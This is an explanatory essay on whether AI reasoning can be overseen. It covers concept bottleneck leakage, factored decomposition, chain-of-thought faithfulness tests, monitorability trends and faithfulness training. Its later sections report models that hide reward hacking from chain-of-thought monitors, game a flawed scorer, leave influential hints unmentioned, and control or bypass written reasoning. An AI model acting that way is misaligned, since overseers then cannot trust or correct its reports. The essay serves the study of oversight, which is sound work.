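A concept bottleneck model uses two neural networks in sequence. The first scores the input on a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a bird has black wings. The second predicts the species from those scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) credits the design to Koh and colleagues in 2020. People can also overwrite a score. For instance, a radiologist can tell the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs and see whether the diagnosis changes.

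But a score can carry more information than whether the concept is present, which researchers call leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to classify each digit as odd or even. The researchers then removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

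A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Take 100 images, half of them odd digits. None is a 4, but some look more like a 4 than others, and the first network gives them these scores for "is a 4":

| | Score 0.10 | Score 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd digits | 40 | 10 |
| Even digits | 10 | 40 |

Both scores mean "almost certainly not a 4". If code rounds them to 0 or 1 before passing them on, all 100 become 0 and the second network can only guess. With the unrounded scores, it can answer "odd" for 0.10 and "even" for 0.01, and be right 80 times. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the leak as the information that the scores add about the answer once the yes-or-no concepts are known:

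```
leak = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)
```

Here y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the scores, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. Without the scores, odd and even are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. With them, the odds are 80 to 20 and the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits, so the leak is 0.28 bits. An overseer who reads "not a 4" beside every image can't tell from that label how the model separated odd from even.

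Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the first network on the concepts alone, before the second network existed, so nothing in its training rewarded it for helping to tell odd digits from even ones. But its score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and that distance happens to contain information about whether the digit is odd or even. Training both networks together can make the leak much larger. Rounding the scores reduces it, but the researchers found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image.

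High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out a leak, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, so researchers have designed direct tests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that uses only the meaning of its concepts should fall to chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage, but LF-CBM, an existing design whose second stage reads continuous scores, leaked strongly.

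Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On a bird-identification task with only 22 concepts, a model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. Another model with 500 unlabelled values alongside the 22 concepts identified 73.3%. With suitable training, correcting a concept by hand still improved this second model's answers. For a typical species, about four of the five inputs that the second model weighted most heavily were the same as in the model with little leakage.

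This is a good case for using such models, but a weaker one for auditing them, since the extra 26 points came from unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for the step from concepts to answer. If a model has no leakage, its concepts fully explain which species it picks, even when it picks the wrong one.

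### Asking each part of a question separately

The parts can also be calls to a large language model. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of prompting a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3:

- Chain of thought: the model writes out its reasoning and then answers.
- Chain-of-thought decomposition: the model writes its reasoning as subquestions and answers, still in one continuous text.
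- Factored decomposition: the model lists subquestions, and software sends each one back to it in a fresh context, without the original question or the rest of the reasoning.

One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. In factored decomposition, the model first generates subquestions about when each band formed, and separate calls return 1996 and 2004. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model rewrites it with that answer filled in. When no more subquestions are needed, a final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses an option.

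The researchers used 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. To test whether the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake and checked whether the answer changed. They also tried to bias the model by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making "A" the correct option in every worked example. The model's reasoning essentially never mentioned these influences, so a drop in accuracy meant that an unstated influence had affected the answer.

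| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Points lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Points lost when every example's answer is "A" | 1.2 | 2.8 | none (gained 2.1) |

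Factored decomposition did best on every faithfulness measure, though the differences in the last row are small and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the gain there to noise. Its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of chain of thought. That is a large share of the benefit of reasoning, because the same model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning.

The subquestion format alone wasn't enough. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the answers depended much more on the text than in an ordinary chain of thought, but a wrong suggestion did even more damage. An answer can follow faithfully from reasoning that was itself biased. Separate contexts address this by restricting what the model can read when it answers a subquestion:

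```
one context:         a_i ~ p(a_i | Q, q_1, a_1, ..., q_i)
separate contexts:   a_i ~ p(a_i | q_i)
```

Q is the original question, including the user's suggestion; q_i is a subquestion, and a_i is its answer. If the model answers all the subquestions in one context, the suggestion stays in its input throughout. If it answers each in a separate context, the suggestion can influence the date given for Paramore only through the wording of q_i, which an overseer can read. The software enforces this limit, so it holds however the model was trained. The date can still be wrong, because the model answers from memory.

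The call that writes the subquestions and the final call both still have access to the user's suggestion. The first could slant the subquestions, and the second could ignore the answers and follow the suggestion. This probably explains much of the remaining 9.2-point drop.

Isolation also caused some of the mistakes, because the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense on its own, got no useful answer, and asked it again without fixing it. Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of the work, calls the lost accuracy an "alignment tax", meaning performance given up for safety, but expresses very low confidence that it would appear elsewhere. The gains in faithfulness deserve similar caution, since they come from one 2023 model and four sets of questions.

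### Steps that use more than their stated inputs

Without separate contexts, reasoning can look like a set of independent parts when it isn't. *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) studies a method called Program Trace Prompting. The prompt describes Python functions and gives examples of the traces they would produce, and the model writes a similar trace for a new problem. One line might report that `sport_for("scored a touchdown")` returned "American football". No code runs, and the model writes the whole trace in a single call, so the steps are only text formatted like a record of executed code.

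Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on its stated inputs. For a step f with inputs x and output y, that means:

```
p(y | f, x) = p(y | f, x, everything earlier in the trace)
```

To test a step, they had the model carry it out alone, put the new result into the trace, and let the model continue from there. They first tried this on `consistent_sports`, a step that compares two sports, after deliberately removing the first sport from its inputs. A real function could not have made the comparison without that input, but accuracy on 190 questions rose from 97.4% to 98.4%. The model could still read the missing sport earlier in the trace.

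When the model carried out the broken step alone, its result matched the original only 56.8% of the time. Yet accuracy stayed at 97.4% when these results were put into the trace, because the model often added a second `consistent_sports` step and got that one right. The final answers did not reveal the broken step, although the traces became slightly longer.

Such steps were rare in the ordinary prompts. Of 25 steps from 12 language tasks, three behaved significantly differently when isolated, and one of those may have changed only because the researchers had interrupted the trace. The results for algorithmic tasks were less clear. The test can expose a step that isn't modular, but passing it doesn't prove that the step is modular. Isolation also lowered average accuracy on 16 steps whose results a program could check, from 97.5% within a full trace to 91.0% alone.

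Cohen and Cohen also found what they call non-local errors, where each step's output looks right but the final answer is wrong. Usually the model had copied the wrong value into a later step. These errors occurred in only 2.6% of traces but made up 22% of all errors, and most came from three tasks. An overseer who checks each step in isolation would miss them. A pipeline in which ordinary code carries each result to the next call prevents this miscopying, though it can still run the wrong sequence of steps.

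Leng, Cohen and colleagues followed up in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) by training a small model to write such traces and checking them with ordinary software. One task was to calculate medical scores by applying a list of rules to a patient's notes. A simple check tested whether the trace contained one evaluation step per rule. Of the traces, 14% failed, and only 21% of those had the right answer, compared with 47% of the traces that passed. Failing the check is a useful warning sign, but passing it is weak evidence that the answer is right, since most of the traces that passed also had wrong answers.

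Another check recalculated the arithmetic in tasks that used a formula. It failed for 49% of the traces, but failures didn't help predict wrong answers, since 84% of answers were right when the check failed and 83% when it passed. The errors may have been small enough to fall within the tolerance allowed for answers, or the answers may not have depended on the written arithmetic.

### Supervising the process or the outcome

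*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) makes the general case for building systems from understandable parts. It was published by Ought, a machine learning lab that was developing a research assistant called Elicit on this principle. In a process-based system, people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust everything to improve the final result. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a process-based system might search for studies, keep the trials on similar people, discard the badly designed ones and summarize the rest.

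Ought argues that for many important questions, such as the effects of a vaccine decades from now, nobody can wait for the outcome. People then have to trust the method, as engineers trusted the plan for deploying the James Webb Space Telescope. Ought also argues that a capable system trained to score well on some measure may find ways to raise the score that defeat the measure's purpose. It considers this less likely if every part of the system has a role that people understand and is judged on how well it performs that role.

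Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe the problem that Subramanian and colleagues had measured. Developers can almost always improve a single metric by training the whole system on it, but this "messes with the meaning of the components". They concede that networks trained as a whole had already outperformed structured systems in vision and language. A commenter replied that anyone running a process-based system would face strong pressure to train it that way too.

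Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, raises a different objection. If each step allows only a little hidden computation, Byrnes does not worry that the AI will secretly plan against its overseers, but doubts that it could do much useful work. If the steps allow a lot, we can only hope that the printed steps describe everything relevant. Byrnes expects process-based supervision to make future systems much less capable, though perhaps it had no such effect on the systems of 2023, or even made them more capable. Most of the essay discusses a different version of the idea, Holden Karnofsky's, which permits long stretches of hidden thinking between steps.

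The performance loss varied widely across the experiments in this section, though they can't settle a dispute about future systems. It was 26 points for the birds, about 4 for factored decomposition and zero for the modules that Subramanian and colleagues supervised on written passages. The loss was so large for the birds because 22 concepts left out much of what distinguishes one species from another. A developer who can't list what matters for a task will also struggle to divide it into steps.

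## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

When a developer can't divide a task into steps, the model can still write out its own, and reasoning models do so at length. An overseer who reads those steps needs to know whether the model used them to reach its answer. Whether it did depends a good deal on how hard the problem is for the model, and partly on how developers got it to write out steps.

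### From worked examples to rewards

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate steps before an answer, in what they called a scratchpad. To teach addition, they turned the method children learn at school into text. The training example for 29 + 57 looks like this, where C is the carried digit and the comments are only for human readers:

```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
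2 + 5 , 6 C: 1      # 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1
, 8 6 C: 0          # 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, nothing to carry
0 8 6
8 6
```

Training pushes the model to give a high probability to each token of this text, a token being the short chunk a model predicts at a time. The models were trained on adding numbers of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size could add with a scratchpad, while those trained only on answers failed even at the largest size tested. On numbers of nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones. Scratchpads also raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5% at predicting the output of small synthetic Python programs. But the method needed many training examples. With only 374 human-written programs to learn from, the scratchpad model got 5% right, compared with 10% for the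 model that answered directly.

This kind of training rewards correct steps because they are the target. But the model gets the same reward for the final "8 6" whether it copies the line above or works the sum out again from the question. Copying is much easier here, so the answer probably depends on the steps, although the training doesn't require it to.

Later, Wei and colleagues prompted a model with worked examples. This did not change the model's weights and involved no reward, so the content of the steps depended on what text the model's earlier training had made likely.

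Developers of reasoning models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, did this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on logic puzzles. The model made eight attempts at each puzzle. Software compared the final answer with the correct one and ignored everything before it. A common formula then gives each attempt a score:

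```
A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)
```

R_i is 1 if attempt i ended in the right answer and 0 if it didn't. If two of the eight attempts were right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two right attempts score about +1.7 and the six wrong ones about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score. If a successful attempt contains a false step, training reinforces that step as strongly as the one that solved the puzzle.

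*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined each step in 1,000 solutions to math problems by Qwen3-8B, a small model. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with the right answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with the wrong answer. A single reward for the whole response would have discouraged those correct steps.

Over many attempts, a step that tends to ruin the answer will appear more often in failures, so training eventually weakens it. Training has no such effect on text that makes no difference to the answer. A model can earn full reward with reasoning that doesn't affect the answer, that leaves out what decided it, or that a reader can't follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes this point in its title. In that paper, "verifiable" refers to whether a separate model can predict the answer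 from the question and the reasoning.

Scoring the reasoning text as well, an obvious remedy, can change what the model writes without changing what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google was looking for reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, those words stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the omissions.

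### Cutting the reasoning short, or breaking it

None of these methods ensures that the answer depends on the written reasoning, so researchers have to test whether it does. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did so in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using the same two tests that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used on factored decomposition.

One test is to delete the end of the model's written reasoning. Ask a model for 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5, and it may write "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" on one line and "= 120" on the next. The researcher removes the second line and has the model answer immediately. The model needed that line if it now gives a different answer, such as 50, but not if it still answers 120.

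The other method is to insert a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one example, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the middle of its reasoning. The model continued from the altered figure, got 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, although the correct 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. Whatever the reason for that choice, the model was using its written reasoning to reach an answer.

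The researchers ran both tests on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged about four sentences, and they cut each one off after each sentence in turn. The sensitivity scores below run from 0 to 1, where 0 means the answer stayed the same wherever they cut the chain or put the mistake.

| Questions | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to a mistake | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
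|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

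The full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. The model could already answer most of the science questions, so its chain did little to produce those answers. A chain can also influence answers without improving them much. On LogiQA, the chain clearly influenced the model's answers, but accuracy rose by only a point.

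Both tests have limits. If the model settles on an answer before it writes, its reasoning might still describe the process correctly, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, but there are more ways for it to be wrong. A changed answer shows that the model used the altered text, but not that the original text was complete. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model may have ignored the chain or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Such corrections were probably rare in four-sentence chains, but they are a more serious complication with current reasoning models, which often recheck their work.

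Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a chain of thought might help other than through its stated reasoning. The extra tokens might give the network more time to compute, but a row of dots in place of the chain didn't improve accuracy. The model might also have hidden useful information in its exact choice of words. Paraphrasing the chain made little difference, which counts against that explanation too.

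The most worrying finding for overseers now is that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning than smaller ones on most of the tasks. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies on its written reasoning when it can't do the task without it. If so, the reasoning should matter less for any given task as models improve.

### Planting a hint

Deleting or damaging parts of a model's written reasoning can show that the model uses it, but can't reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out. To test for such omissions, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint towards a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint usually caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it.

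In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. In one case, the model had to decide whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence about sport. Normally it reasoned that the sentence was plausible because Rooney is a soccer player and shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. The researchers then gave it worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". For the Rooney sentence, option A was "implausible". The model now wrote that "the eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or to golf, and chose A. Its reasoning didn't mention the pattern in the examples.

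Across 13 tasks, such hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 points, and the models almost never mentioned them.

Those models had learned to write reasoning mainly from prompts. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on models that had learned it through reinforcement learning. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. With more training on outcomes, the rate rose at first and then levelled off, at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

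In later work, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) also used a professor's opinion as a cue. R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning training seems to help considerably, but the rate for the same model also depends on the hint and on what the graders accept as a mention.

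METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then varied the difficulty of the hints. For its 2025 post *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, it gave models hints that took work to use, such as an answer the model had to calculate. When a hint was too complicated to use without written steps, the models almost always showed the work. Models in the earlier studies left hints unmentioned largely because those hints were simple enough to use without written steps.

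When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a simple influence, such as who asked or which answer the user seems to want, an overseer has only weak evidence that the influence played no part. The hint test covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant. In a real case, the overseer can't compare the model's answer with its answer to a copy of the question that lacks the influence, because no such copy is supplied.

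### Why hard problems may have to pass through the text

METR's result is what one would expect from how these networks compute. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. Each layer can use internal results from earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers, so nothing travels back down inside the network. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token, which it then reads as input.

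This limits how many operations a model can do one after another. If the stack has L layers and the answer is a single token, the longest possible sequences are:

```
no written steps:     L layers
n written tokens:     (n + 1) × L layers
```

A model with 100 layers that answers immediately can do at most 100 layers of work in sequence. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, the limit rises to 100,100. Nye and colleagues suggested in 2021 that this was why scratchpads worked, since a model with a fixed number of layers can't otherwise spend longer on a harder problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses the same limit to argue that reasoning can be overseen, because if a task requires enough steps in sequence, some of the information the model uses must appear in its chain of thought.

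The argument is sound, but it applies only to tasks that need more sequential work than one pass through the layers allows. Following a professor's suggestion and recalling a fact aren't such tasks. Work that the network can do in parallel never has to appear in the text, and the information that does appear could be a fragment that a reader would misunderstand. Lanham and colleagues' results still fit the argument, because the chain of thought mattered most on algebra, where the model did worst without it.

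Wang, Wang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that outcome training can produce sound reasoning when a task demands it. Their puzzles list facts and rules, such as "If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and offer four conclusions, of which exactly one follows. The real puzzles use made-up words for the attributes, so the model has to search for a proof rather than rely on knowledge about mammals. During training, its responses grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600, although the reward didn't depend on length, and its accuracy rose from 34% to 90%. When the researchers assigned rewards at random, responses got shorter and accuracy stayed near its starting point.

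The researchers then audited the reasoning. The trained model attempted 500 new puzzles four times each and got 1,768 of the 2,000 attempts right. From those, software extracted every statement of the form "Alice is (not) such-and-such", leaving out suppositions, and a theorem prover found that 94.6% of the about 89,000 statements followed from the puzzle's facts. A stricter test checked whether the final answer followed from statements the model had already made. In 10.6% of the correct attempts, it did not. The researchers call this figure a conservative upper bound, because the test also rejects valid arguments that skip a step or proceed by elimination.

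An average response contained 50 such statements, so even at 94.6%, a typical correct answer includes between two and three unsupported ones. An overseer who checks only one line will usually miss them.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the model to imitate correct proofs, much as Nye and colleagues had done with sums. This copy made fewer than seven statements per response, 98.2% of which followed logically, and 97.7% of its answers passed the strict test. But its average score on eight other benchmarks fell from 49% to 24%, while the outcome-trained model's rose to 56%. A developer who wants a generally useful model therefore has a reason to choose outcome training, even though the resulting reasoning is messier.

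The audit measures whether the written proof is valid, not whether the model used it to reach the answer. In principle, the network could find the answer by some other route and write a valid proof afterwards. That seems unlikely for these puzzles, given how much the model had to write before its accuracy improved. But this setup is close to the ideal case for the serial-work argument, because the model is small, the proofs are long and there are no shortcuts. Most questions people ask a chatbot have plenty of shortcuts.

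### Harder problems without written steps

An overseer can rely on this argument only while the tasks that matter are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. The range of tasks models can do without writing has grown quickly. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, based on its tests of new models before release. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

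One test used math problems that the model had to solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

Both numbers are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long a model "thought". A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may not need a long sequence of operations inside a network. A student works through cases one at a time and has to rediscover tricks, whereas a network may try many cases in parallel and recall a trick from its training data. So the limit on sequential work may be unchanged, even though the model gets much more done within it. This is little reassurance to an overseer, because the argument was supposed to guarantee that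 work of about this difficulty would appear in the text.

OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier. Pachocki and colleagues studied what makes models better at reasoning without a chain of thought, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). One factor is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text before any further training:

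```
perplexity = exp( −average of log p(token | earlier tokens) )
```

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were always guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The OpenAI researchers found that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps, and that some changes to architecture also improve this kind of reasoning. On LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and called on every leading developer to publish its own figures.

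This kind of correlation can't fully separate perplexity from everything else that improves between generations of models. But if the link is causal, developers couldn't avoid the side effect without giving up some of the progress, because the first stage of training is meant to lower perplexity.

A model that can do a calculation without written steps may still write them, and the steps may be accurate. But there is less reason to think it had to write them to reach its answer.

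### Control over what the text contains

Even when a problem forces a model to write out its reasoning, the overseer relies on the model to write in a form that people recognize. Researchers therefore measure how much a model can control its reasoning text. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a summary of a study that OpenAI published in March 2026, explains that deliberate evasion is hard to measure directly, because current models seem to lack reasons to evade a monitor, and a model that failed to evade one might be either incapable of it or honest. As a proxy, the researchers tested whether a model can follow explicit instructions about what may appear in its reasoning while it solves a real task.

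OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their written reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but control declined when the models reasoned for longer and after additional training. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time.

Later results have weakened that conclusion somewhat. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very highly on the same kind of test, and it still scored above every newer model in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. In November, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. This seems to conflict with the March finding that control falls with further training, but both can be true because "further training" covers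 many different procedures. Developers can no longer assume, however, that more training will keep control low.

AISI's tests are consistent with this. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but had difficulty doing so once the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI restricts the finding to models acting on explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. For now, longer reasoning therefore still helps the overseer, because a long and difficult task requires more written steps and makes it harder for the model to control them all.

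Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can work without text and control what it writes might still be easy to monitor, because it does neither unprompted. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which summarizes the December findings, makes a similar judgement about oversight more broadly.

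### Models that loop

The serial-work argument also assumes that a token passes through the stack of layers once. A looped transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token. Each pass takes the output of the previous one as its input, so results do travel from the top of the looped layers back to the bottom, and they do so without appearing as text. If the model repeats the whole stack r times, the ceiling becomes:

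```
n written tokens, r loops:     (n + 1) × L × r layers
```

A model that runs its 100 layers four times could do 400 layers of sequential work before writing anything. The earlier argument still holds, since a hard enough problem will exceed that limit, but each extra loop raises the difficulty at which the model has to start writing.

In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed press reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. A week later, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treated the architecture as a rumour and questioned whether looping has anything to do with a hidden chain of thought. Astra's 40-minute result is consistent with the rumour, but Astra presumably differs from its predecessors in many other ways, so we can't tell from comparing whole models how much of the gain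 came from looping, if Astra loops at all.

An overseer can't tell from a model's response or its log of tool calls whether the model looped four times or not at all. To judge how much the model could have worked out before it wrote its first line, the overseer needs either the developer's account of the architecture or a test like AISI's, which removes the written steps and measures what the model can still solve.

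## Can models be trained to explain themselves accurately?

A developer who finds that a model's reasoning leaves out what decided its answers could try to fix this by rewarding accurate explanations. But the reward has to come from a grader, either a person or another model, and the grader can't see the process that the explanation is supposed to describe:

```
reward        = grade(question, explanation, answer)
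faithfulness  = match(explanation, process inside the network)
```

Suppose a model picks option B because the user mentioned that a professor favours it. Its explanation could attribute the choice to the professor's opinion or to the properties of some enzyme. A grader who sees only the text will probably give the enzyme explanation a higher mark, because it looks like what a good student would write. Training on such marks makes explanations more plausible but can make them less faithful.

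Baker and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, added an automated monitor of the chain of thought to an agent's reward. A little of this training produced more capable and better aligned agents, but with too much, the agents kept reward hacking and hid it, as in Google's small training run. The researchers suggest that developers may have to avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought and accept some loss of performance.

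Keeping the reasoning away from the grader doesn't fully solve the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) identifies two reasons. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both. Rewarding brevity can also obscure reasoning. In a coin-flip task described in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, a length penalty forced a model into abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence.

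*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a math experiment with a deliberate flaw in the scoring, which accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. One problem asked how much of a small snowball is left when a larger one has half melted. A model trained to satisfy both the scoring and a monitor worked through the geometry, concluded that half was left, and then answered −50. The monitor classified the attempt as genuine. In this experiment, the reasoning and answers diverged even when the researchers rewarded only the answers, and adding the monitor's reward widened the gap.

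A better reward must compare the explanation with some ground truth. Researchers have tried to get it from recorded program runs, the model's own output probabilities and measurements of the network's internals.

### Explanations checked against a program run

When the explanation is about what a program does, an interpreter can supply the truth. Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Think Like You Execute*, built a pipeline at IBM that turns recorded runs into training data. One of their examples is a function that searches a list for a peak. Here it runs on the list 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, with the values from the run added as comments:

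```python
def find_peak(arr):
    left, right = 0, len(arr) - 1      # left = 0, right = 4
    while left < right:
        mid = (left + right) // 2      # mid = 2, then mid = 1
        if arr[mid] < arr[mid + 1]:    # 5 < 4 is false, then 3 < 5 is true
            left = mid + 1             # second pass: left = 2
        else:
            right = mid                # first pass: right = 2
    return left                        # returns 2
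```

This program compares item 2 with item 3 and then moves left. A language model that explained the code without a recording wrote that the program compares item 2 with item 1 and then moves right. The explanation sounds fine, and a grader who didn't trace the code would probably accept it.

The pipeline first has a model write programming problems, each with five candidate solutions and 25 tests. Software runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is its number of solutions multiplied by the number of tests they pass, so four solutions that pass 18 tests score 72. The pipeline keeps the highest-scoring group, on the theory that independently written solutions and tests rarely agree by accident. On problems with known solutions, groups that scored above 60 were right 96.9% of the time, while groups that scored below 15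 were right 6.1% of the time.

Next, a tracing tool records each line the chosen program executes and each change in its variables. A language model then describes this trace in prose. Another step checks whether the variable names, values and branches mentioned in each sentence appear in the nearby part of the trace. The pipeline discards an explanation if it fails this check or gives the wrong input or output. About 30% of the samples failed, and 54,000 remained after other cleaning.

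Thakur and colleagues trained small models on subsets of this data. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on LiveCodeBench-Exec, a benchmark in which a model predicts a program's output without running it:

| Training data | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| Questions and answers without explanations | 52.7 |
| Explanations written without a recording and chosen by a judge model | 59.3 |
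| Explanations of recordings, from code with one solution and one test | 62.1 |
| Full pipeline | 68.2 |

The recordings clearly helped. It is harder to tell how much the check against them helped, since none of these conditions used recordings of equally well-tested code without the check. One model, Granite-3.3-8B, learned more from 25,000 examples than from all 54,000, which Thakur and colleagues also credit to verification. But both sets had passed the same check. A likelier reason seems to be that the smaller set contained only problems the model couldn't already solve.

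The training did not visibly reduce coding ability, and Qwen went from solving 62.0% of problems on HumanEval, a test of writing code, to solving 81.5%. Accuracy also carried over to programs outside the training data. However, all the tests involved code, so they can't show whether a model that has learned to describe Python accurately will also describe legal arguments more accurately.

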